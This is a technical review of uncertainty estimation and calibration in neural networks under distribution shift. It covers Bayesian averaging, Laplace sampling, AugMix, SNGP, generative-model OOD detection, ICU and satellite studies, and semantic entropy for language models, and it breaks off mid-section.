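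Data augmentation can't be the whole explanation. Wenzel and colleagues used none on the film reviews, and cold posteriors did better there too. They also tested the image network without augmentation or similar tricks, and the effect remained, though they call that experiment slightly inconclusive. The two groups used different samplers, so errors in the one that needs less compute may account for some of the difference between their results.

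The HMC result is still good evidence that the exact average is worth approximating on familiar data, which supports Wilson's premise. It also shows that a large ensemble does not fully reproduce that average. The paper makes more cautious claims about unfamiliar data and says a colder posterior may help under distribution shift.

### How exact averaging can fail under covariate shift

The posterior is narrow only where the training data constrain the weights. A weight that never affected a training prediction keeps its full prior uncertainty, and a shift in the inputs can make it affect predictions.

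Take a classifier for cats and dogs, and suppose that 400 pixels are black, with value 0, in every training picture. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the network have one hidden unit,

$$h = \max\Bigl(0,\; a + \sum_{i=1}^{400} v_i x_i\Bigr),$$

where the $x_i$ are the black pixels, the $v_i$ are their weights, and a comes from the rest of the picture. The score for "cat" over "dog" is 2 − h.

1. During training every $x_i$ is 0, so $v_i x_i$ is 0 whatever the weight is. The data give no information about $v_i$, and its posterior is the same as its prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
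2. On an ordinary picture of a cat with a = 1, the pixels are still black and the random weights have no effect. The score is 1, and "cat" gets a probability of 0.73.
3. Now a fault in the camera turns the 400 pixels white, with value 1. Each network drawn from the posterior adds up its own 400 random weights, and the sum has a standard deviation of 20.
4. In 48% of the sampled networks, the sum is negative enough to switch the hidden unit off, so "cat" gets 0.88. In most of the others, h is so large that "dog" gets nearly all the probability. The average for "cat" is about 0.47, and the answer changes to "dog".

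Ordinary training avoids the problem by luck. Only weight decay acts on the weight $v_i$, so $v_i$ shrinks towards zero, and the network ignores the white pixels and still gives "cat" 0.73. The same happens in every member of a deep ensemble. Variational inference does not shrink such a weight, because its objective does not penalize leaving the weight at its prior.

Izmailov and colleagues explain this mechanism in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), which finds that nearly exact Bayesian averages can do worse on shifted data than ordinary training. Their remedy is a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. If each $v_i$ had a prior variance of 0.0001, the sum of the 400 weights would have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and the probability of "cat" would stay at about 0.73. The cold posterior that Wenzel and colleagues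 describe would also help, because cooling narrows the prior. The drawback of both remedies is that the network no longer becomes less confident when given a picture with 400 white pixels that it has never seen before.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) argues for the opposite correction. Slavutsky and Blei object that the posterior over the weights stays the same whatever new input arrives, although an input far from the training data should make us less sure which weights are right. They use a similar example, a model with two inputs, one of which is constant in training. The data can't separate the effect of the constant input from the intercept, so many combinations of that input's weight and the intercept fit equally well until the input starts to vary.

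They propose a prior that depends on the new input as well as on the training inputs. For two classes, its logarithm adds up

$$\ln p + \ln(1-p)$$

over all these inputs, where p is the probability that a given setting of the weights assigns to one class. The sum for a single input is −1.39 when p is 0.5 and −4.62 when p is 0.99. Weights that give the new input 0.99 therefore get about 25 times less prior probability than weights that leave it undecided, if the two settings agree on the training inputs. The true labels of the training data then pull the weights back towards confident predictions, but the new input has no label to do this.

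To avoid a separate calculation for each new input, Slavutsky and Blei train a second network that takes the input and returns a mean and a spread for the last-layer weights. To give this network examples of shift, they draw many small random samples from the training set. A sample of ten or twenty cases often has an unusual mix of inputs, so it can stand in for a shifted population. They prove that with enough samples at least one will be close to the real shift, provided the shifted inputs fall within the range of the training data. Images from a new scanner may well fall outside that range.

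In all six image experiments, their method was more accurate than three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data. The idea is interesting, but the tests were fairly easy. In three of them, 10% of the 5,000 training images already had the same corruption as most of the test images. The other three used only 500 photographs of faces. The main results on real images report accuracy but not calibration, and the paper doesn't compare the method with deep ensembles or HMC.

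### Why Laplace samples fail in larger networks

HMC is too slow for most purposes, so in practice people choose among faster approximations, which have often failed for reasons unrelated to shift. Hauberg blames redundant settings of the weights for the Laplace approximation's failure on larger networks, and says other Bayesian approximations follow the same pattern. In the abstract for an earlier talk, *Reparametrization invariance in Bayesian approximations*, Hauberg calls Bayesian analysis of deep networks largely unsuccessful.

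The larger a network is, the smaller the share of directions in weight space that affect its training predictions. With n training examples and K classes, a network makes nK training predictions, and to a first approximation, at most nK independent directions can change any of them. For 10,000 images in ten classes, that is 100,000 directions. A network with a million weights has at least 900,000 other directions, in which the training data don't constrain the weights at all. In his second lecture at DTU, Hauberg shows the same trend for networks trained on 10,000 pictures of clothing.

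As in the earlier example with two weights, random draws from the Laplace approximation move so far along these free directions that the network may no longer fit even its training data. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* proves that this movement causes the poor fit. Linearised Laplace avoids the problem, and Hauberg finds it remarkable that a cruder version of the network predicts better.

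His group's own method deliberately uses the free directions. It draws a random change to the weights and removes every part that would alter a training prediction, so the sampled networks agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Doing this directly would require a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so the method takes one batch of training data at a time, removes the part of the change that affects that batch, and cycles through the batches until nothing is left to remove.

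This scales to networks of useful size. Hauberg applied it to a network with 28 million weights trained on ImageNet, and it improved detection of unfamiliar images in a test on a separate collection of photographs of places. In an image-generating network with 50 million weights, the uncertainty correlated at 0.92 with the network's errors in reproducing pictures of skin. Performance on familiar data did not change.

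Hauberg's method would set the weights of the 400 black pixels at random, as the exact posterior does, because those weights are free directions. The sampled networks would then disagree about the picture with white pixels, which makes it easy to flag as unfamiliar, but their average could give the wrong animal. Hauberg's tests on unfamiliar images mostly measure whether the uncertainty rises, so a method can pass them while getting more of its answers wrong on distorted images. A user could avoid these extra errors by taking the answer from the original trained network and using the disagreement among the samples only as a warning.

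## Can a single network be made to notice unfamiliar inputs?

A single network can detect many unfamiliar inputs in a fraction of an ensemble's running time, but no method does this reliably for every kind of input. Tran and colleagues present two partly conflicting assumptions that can be built into a network as an alternative to averaging. One is that predictions should stay the same when an image changes in ways that don't affect its label. The other is that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. A network trained to ignore blur will classify more blurred photographs correctly but is less likely to flag them as unusual.

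### AugMix

Since training on one kind of image damage gives little protection against others, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, train on a large random variety of mild changes. Each training photograph goes through five steps:

1. Make three altered copies, each with a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
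2. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original photograph in random proportions.
4. Repeat the process to get a second mixed image.
5. Run the original and both mixed images through the network. The loss is the usual log loss on the original, plus a penalty if the three predictions differ.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, while a blend keeps much of the original. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

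$$H\left[\frac{p_1+p_2+p_3}{3}\right] - \frac{H[p_1]+H[p_2]+H[p_3]}{3},$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the three predictions and H is entropy. This is the same formula as the model part of the entropy split, but with three versions of one image in place of three sampled networks. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "cat" 0.9 for the original, then 0.9 and 0.3 for the mixed images. The penalty is 0.61 − 0.42 = 0.19. If all three predictions were 0.9, it would be zero.

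Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, after excluding from AugMix any operation that resembled the test corruptions, such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. The table shows averages over four network designs. They measured calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so large gaps count for more than in ECE.

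| Training | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

AugMix more than halved the error on corrupted images and cut the calibration error by nearly two-thirds. Mixup also improved calibration on corrupted images, but made it much worse on clean ones. On ImageNet-C, AugMix improved accuracy less, reducing the error relative to AlexNet from 80.6% to 68.4%. An ensemble trained with AugMix lost accuracy as the ImageNet-C corruptions became more severe, but its calibration error stayed almost steady, so AugMix seems to provide some benefit beyond that of averaging.

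Most of the improvement came from the variety of the random chains, which alone reduced one network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 26.9% with standard training to 17.0%. Mixing the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 11.2%.

The main limitation is that someone has to know which changes to an image don't change its correct label. Hendrycks and colleagues show that altering a bird's colours can make it look like a different species. They also tested only images that had a correct label. Nothing in the method would make a network less confident about a house number when its only classes are animals and vehicles.

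### Distance awareness

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundaries between classes, so the classifier can be confident about an input that is far from all its training data. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that uncertainty should also reflect distance from the training data. Two of them, Tran and Lakshminarayanan, taught the NeurIPS tutorial.

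Their argument considers the worst case. Nothing in the training data constrains the correct label of an unfamiliar input, so suppose an opponent can choose it. With three classes, a forecast of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 risks a log loss of 4.6, while equal probabilities guarantee a loss of 1.10. The safest forecast is therefore

$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{familiar})\,p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) + P(\text{unfamiliar})\,\frac{1}{K},$$

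where $p_{\text{train}}$ is what the network learned from its training data and K is the number of classes. If the network gives "cat" 0.9 and the input has an even chance of being familiar, the forecast for "cat" should be 0.62.

This formula requires the probability that an input is familiar, and Liu and colleagues use distance as a guide to it. They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises with the input's average squared distance from the training data. Taken literally, this definition can require a model to be more certain about an unfamiliar input than a familiar one. If the training data form two equal clusters, at −5 and 5, the average squared distance is 25 for an input at 0, in the empty gap, but 50 for an input at 5, in the middle of a cluster. Their method avoids this problem because it uses a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends mostly on the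 nearest training examples.

### How SNGP works

The method is called SNGP, for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, and it changes an ordinary network in two places.

One change limits how far the hidden layers can distort distances. Without it, a network trained to separate cats from trucks may give dogs the same features as cats, and no last layer could then distinguish them. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a learned term g(x) to their input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor α < 1, the block multiplies the distance between any two inputs by something between 1 − α and 1 + α. To enforce a limit, the training program estimates each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm is above the limit, the program scales the weights down.

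This guarantee is weak for deep networks. With α = 0.5, ten blocks could multiply a distance by anything from 0.001 to 58. Liu and colleagues also got the best results with image networks only with a looser limit than their proof allows. They leave open whether preserving distances is why the method works.

The other change replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It measures the similarity of two inputs by the distance d between their hidden features, as exp(−d²/2). This is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Comparing every pair of training examples would take too long, so SNGP passes the features through 1,024 fixed random cosine functions, chosen so that the product of two inputs' outputs approximates their similarity. Each class score is a weighted sum of these outputs. A Laplace approximation for the weights gives the variance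 of a score:

$$\phi^\top\Bigl(I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of 1,024 outputs for the new input, $\phi_i$ is the list for training example $i$, $p_i$ is the network's predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to the class, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

If the new input resembles no training example, φ has almost nothing in common with any $\phi_i$, and the variance stays near its starting value of 1. If 100 training examples have the same features as the new input and a $p_i$ of 0.5, the variance falls to 1/26, or about 0.04. The scores also approach zero far from the data, which moves the probabilities towards 1/K. SNGP then draws ten random sets of scores and averages their softmax outputs. Only this final step is random, so each input goes through the network once.

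### Results on images and dialogue

OOD detection is measured by precision, the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) summarises both over all thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. Liu and colleagues trained 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs as the unfamiliar images.

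| Method | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |
| Distance limits only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |

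SNGP was less accurate than the ensemble, but it was about as well calibrated on corrupted images and slightly better at detecting unfamiliar ones, and it took a sixth of the time. SNGP's two changes improved calibration only when combined. The comparison may favour SNGP a little, because Liu and colleagues chose an uncertainty score they had found to work better for distance-aware models.

They also tested requests to a dialogue system. An assistant that handles weather questions should flag a question about a bank balance as one it can't answer. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on requests for 150 services, then added 1,500 requests that belonged to none of them for testing. The AUPR was 0.757 for the ordinary network, 0.862 for an ensemble of ten and 0.880 for SNGP. SNGP's lead over the ensemble is about as large as the variation between runs, but it took 17 milliseconds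 per request and the ensemble took 84. Most of the benefit on text seems to come from the new last layer, a Gaussian process, which reached 0.831 on its own. Limiting distances alone gave 0.733, slightly worse than the ordinary network.

### Why not model the inputs themselves?

Unlike a classifier, which learns which label goes with an input, a generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, p(x). One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is therefore to train a generative model on the same data as the classifier and reject any input with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46, and images of house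 numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model gave a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

The same thing happened with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Stopping the training early didn't help. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers.

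A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in the training images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest for a blank image, where every value is 0, although the model would practically never generate one. Images whose values vary half as much as those in the training images are nearer that peak, so they get a higher density than the training images.

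Images of house numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the term in Glow's formula that measures how the model stretches volume, but the problem remained when they held that term constant. They could explain the difference in this restricted model by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log density.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that some generative models mainly learn correlations between pixels rather than what objects are present. They also argue that even a perfect model of p(x) would not be enough, because it gives only an input's density among familiar inputs, and deciding whether the input is unfamiliar also requires its density among unfamiliar ones. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of cats and dogs, divided evenly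 among 10 cat breeds and 1,000 dog breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the breeds correctly will rate every dog as 100 times less likely than a cat.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a generative model without relying on density. The model, a normalising flow, turns each image into a list of numbers that should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve, and the method tests whether they do. A list of zeros has the highest possible density but fails this test. The method needs no unfamiliar examples or further training, and users can set the rate of false alarms in advance. Setting that rate doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the method misses, which depends on the properties it tests. A list of zeros, for instance, would pass a test of its average but fail a test of its spread. Li and colleagues raise this problem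 for similar methods.

### A test on intensive-care patients

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested uncertainty methods on hospital records, where an unfamiliar input is harder to define than it is with images of house numbers. Ulmer and colleagues trained models to predict, from the first 48 hours of intensive care, whether a patient would die in hospital. One dataset contained 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and the other contained 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. The methods included temperature scaling, dropout, Bayes by Backprop, several kinds of ensemble, and two simple models of the inputs.

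They scored detection by AUROC, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

In one experiment, they multiplied a randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most of the classifiers became more confident, and their AUROC fell well below 0.5. This fits Hein and colleagues' theorem about inputs far from the training data. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble helped little because its members were mostly confident in the same regions. The two models of the inputs detected the change. Bayes by Backprop also detected it, but was much worse at predicting deaths.

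In another experiment, Ulmer and colleagues removed a group of patients from training, such as those with epilepsy or emergency admissions, and tested whether the models could detect them as unfamiliar. Newborns were the only group the models could detect. For emergency admissions, detection was barely better than guessing. The AUROC for predicting death in this group was between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general, so the models would have given worse predictions for these patients without warning.

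The classifiers also mostly failed to recognise patients from the other dataset as unfamiliar, although the two sets of patients hardly overlapped when plotted. But the predictions of death remained accurate, so a model isn't necessarily wrong about an unfamiliar patient. A hospital probably cares more about detecting errors than about detecting unfamiliarity, since flagging thousands of correct predictions would waste doctors' time.

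### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues, who include Wilson of the ICML tutorial, argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is unsuited to detecting OOD inputs. One group of methods checks whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Another checks whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither check determines whether the input comes from a different distribution.

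A network's uncertainty about the label can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects have more than one reasonable label, so networks often have low confidence in any one label. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it confidently classified dogs as trucks. They also tested 14 networks on three sets of images outside the ImageNet classes, setting each confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the networks also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, a detector would flag about 34 of them, along with 495 familiar ones.

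Distances between features fail for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the nearest class in feature space. The AUROC was 0.537, because nothing in training had required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Even when the features contain the difference, the detector has no information about which ones matter. Using unfamiliar examples to choose the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

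They make a similar argument against Bayesian methods and ensembles. Model uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, but unfamiliar inputs don't become less common. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew. This objection is too broad, because it depends on the data eventually determining every weight. In the earlier example, the weights for pixels that are black in every training picture stay uncertain however many pictures one collects.

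Training on unfamiliar examples helps only if they resemble the ones that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third class for everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice. In another experiment, they trained a network to be unsure about a large collection of extra images, which improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by over 10% on distorted or restyled images of the known classes. They therefore advise deciding first whether a system should stay accurate under a shift or flag it.

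Li and colleagues attack a stronger claim than the case for distance awareness requires. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a follow-up to SNGP, recommends considering both distance from the training data and distance from the class boundary, which it treats as equally important. Li and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of score helped on some datasets but not consistently. Their main experiments don't include SNGP, which is designed to stop the hidden layers from discarding differences, such as those between cats and dogs. But a network that preserves more differences also preserves more irrelevant ones, so SNGP probably solves only part of the problem.

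*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports the point about irrelevant features. Balachandran compared detectors that had seen only familiar data with a simple classifier that had also seen labelled unfamiliar examples. Across 19 settings with images, documents and text, the classifier reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and the detectors never matched it. The gap varied a lot. On four types of document, feature distance scored 0.86 to 0.94 and the classifier 0.96 to 0.99, so the detectors were still useful. But for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier scored 0.88.

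Balachandran also shows how easily a test can mislead. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, far worse than guessing, because memos were among the classes used to train the network and fit the detector. When memos were removed from the data for both steps, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign that this mistake is common in published benchmarks.

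These results support collecting examples of the unfamiliar inputs one expects. The operator of a dialogue system can do this by saving requests the system couldn't handle. A self-driving car encounters different unfamiliar inputs each time, so its designers have to rely on detectors that may miss them.

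## Do these lessons hold for large pretrained models?

Large pretrained models are usually better calibrated than the networks in the 2020 tutorials, but their confidence still tends to change less than their accuracy when a task gets harder. A pretrained model learns from a very large general dataset before users apply it directly or adapt it to their own task. The tutorial's lecturers noticed the improvement early, and it appears in Tran and Nado's 2021 slide on large models. The slide before it repeats the older lesson that ensembles help at every model size.

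Their evidence on calibration came from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which Tran co-wrote and which compared 180 image models from 16 families. Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated, but Minderer and colleagues found that several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated. The best were vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters in most earlier image networks. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean ImageNet photographs but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

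The amount of pretraining did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of a 50-layer network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) on ImageNet were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The researchers suspect that network design matters more, but the families were also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of design.

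Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean data did not usually predict good calibration under shift, but they compared methods applied to the same kind of network. Minderer and colleagues compared model families and found that those with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet mostly still had it on new photographs, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult images. In these tests, clean results were more useful for choosing a model than for choosing how to correct it.

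A small advantage in calibration may not matter much either. In one pair of models, the larger model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. Minderer and colleagues assigned one penalty to each error and another to each deferral, and the larger model had the lower overall penalty at every deferral rate up to 70%.

### Underconfidence on familiar photographs

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the opposite of the overconfidence described in the tutorials. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of only 0.038.

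The newer models' calibration improved under distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, a test set collected later by the same procedure, their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original images, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. The same contrast appeared on corrupted images.

Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a two-class network has the same confidence on every clean image and a slightly lower one on every corrupted image:

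| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Corrupted | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

On the corrupted images, accuracy falls by 20 points and confidence by only 7, which is the failure the 2019 benchmark found. But the network was 9 points underconfident on clean images, so it ends up only 4 points overconfident, and its ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.04. Temperature scaling on clean images removes the initial underconfidence. The best temperature is 0.67, which raises confidence on all images and leaves the network 12 points overconfident on the corrupted ones.

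Hekler and colleagues saw this happen with EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. Tran and colleagues' warning about temperature scaling still applies, and it should be stronger for some newer models because scaling can worsen their calibration. Cancellation is only part of the explanation. The newer models' confidence also tracked their accuracy better than the older models' did.

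The lesson that neural networks are overconfident needs qualifying. Confidence tends to fall less than accuracy under distribution shift, but whether a model ends up overconfident also depends on how over- or underconfident it was before the shift.

The good results did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the models to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional models, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues had found on ImageNet. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin photographs, every model's ECE rose along with its error rate. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on very many similar images, rather than from the design of the networks. Their study didn't vary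 these factors separately, so this explanation is only plausible, but it is still a good reason for a hospital not to choose a model by its calibration on ImageNet.

### Real shifts on eight tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on real shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as new scanners, different stains on tissue samples, and photographs from other regions. Some started from random weights and others from pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2. The pretrained group was better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction the researchers applied. After a further test, they attributed the gain under shift to pretraining rather than model size. This contradicts Minderer and colleagues less than it seems to, because they compared more pretraining with less, and even their smallest amount was 1.3 million images.

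Averaging three models still improved calibration under shift, and ensembles of pretrained models gave the best results overall. Roschewitz and colleagues drew the ensemble members at random from a pool with several different starting models, so the members did not all start from the same weights. A team could get similar variety by adapting three different public models instead of adapting one model three times.

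The order of averaging and temperature scaling also mattered. Rahaman and Thiery had advised averaging the members' predictions first and fitting a temperature afterwards. On several of the eight tasks, this worked better on familiar data, but correcting each member before averaging worked better under shift, probably because the resulting underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes.

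Roschewitz and colleagues improved the calibration of single models under shift by adding photographs of textures, such as fabric or stone, to the images used for fitting the temperature. They added about one texture for every ten familiar images. Textures belong to none of the classes, so they probably lower the fitted confidence in general. Calibration under shift improved on all eight tasks, including mammograms, which look nothing like textures. But adding textures sometimes made calibration on familiar data much worse, and in ensembles it often made calibration under shift worse.

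Many of the other improvements under shift also made results on familiar data worse. A team that checks calibration only on familiar data would tend to reject the models that do best after a shift.

### Satellite images under cloud

Pretraining does not guarantee good calibration under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 feature extractors for satellite and aerial images. Eight were pretrained on such images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers froze each extractor and trained only a final layer on each of four classification tasks. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The table gives the average ECE on clean images and at the third of five cloud levels.

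| Pretraining images | Clean | Cloudy | Cloudy, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

On clean images, the two groups were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Under cloud, the models pretrained on the more relevant images were much more overconfident. Temperature scaling made no useful difference because Lehmann and colleagues fitted it on clean images, as most operators would have to.

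Other remedies did little better. Using a Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Ensembles of five final layers helped somewhat under moderate cloud, but under the heaviest cloud one model's ensemble was worse calibrated than a single layer. This is a weak test of ensembles because the five members shared all their features.

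Deferral also failed. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions normally makes the rest more accurate, but this gain shrank to nothing as the images got worse. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third cloud level and 0.15 at the fifth, and many of the errors had high confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite models' features change too little when an image is damaged. They measured how similar the arrangement of features was for clean and corrupted images, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, this similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.71 for the satellite models and from 0.83 to 0.40 for the others. If the features hardly change, the final layer gets nearly the same input, so its confidence stays about the same. This resembles the earlier finding that feature vectors keep their length on noisy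 images. The evidence is only a correlation, and one satellite model, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its features changed fairly little.

Models' ECE rankings on clean images were almost unrelated to their rankings under cloud, so Minderer and colleagues' encouraging ImageNet result doesn't hold everywhere. The corruptions were artificial and often severe, and adapting the whole model instead of one layer might change the outcome. But many people use satellite models in this frozen form, and Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration results in any of 152 papers that introduced such models.

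### Many phrasings of one answer

The 2020 lessons applied easily to the first pretrained language models because people used them as classifiers. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and RoBERTa on tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. On unfamiliar kinds of text, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older models. Temperature scaling reduced the error further on familiar text, while unfamiliar text benefited from label smoothing, which moves a little of the probability in each training label from the correct class to the others.

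A chatbot instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer with T tokens is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35, even if they mean the same thing. Taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, gives 0.9 for both. But it doesn't solve the larger problem that probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A model can therefore look unsure of the answer when it is unsure only about the wording.

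Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead. Gal, who gives the Oxford lectures, was one of them. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model can make this judgement.
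3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over groups.

In the simplest version, each group's probability is its share of the answers. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. The second asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and the correct answer is the G12C form of the protein KRAS.

| Sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
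| "Paris" 4 times, "It's Paris" 3 times, "France's capital Paris" 3 times | 1.09 | 0 |
| "KRAS G12C" 6 times, "KRAS G12D" 4 times | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model looks less certain about the capital of France than about the drug question if we measure uncertainty by the wording of its answers. Measuring it by their meaning correctly shows uncertainty only about the drug question.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used AUROC to measure how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, entropy over wordings 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal features to recognise wrong answers 0.687. The classifier got worse on question sets unlike its training data. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so it has no training set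 that new questions could differ from.

The grouping step can wrongly separate acceptable answers. When one model gave a launch date sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and indicated uncertainty. More seriously, semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time. If the training data contain a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy is then zero.

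Sampling several answers from the same model is the closest that most users of a large language model can get to an ensemble. The 2020 advice to compare several predictions still applies, but disagreement between the answers no longer measures model uncertainty as the tutorial defines it, because they all come from the probabilities of one network with the same weights.

### How preference training changes calibration

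A high AUROC shows that uncertain answers are wrong more often, but not that the model is calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration directly. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

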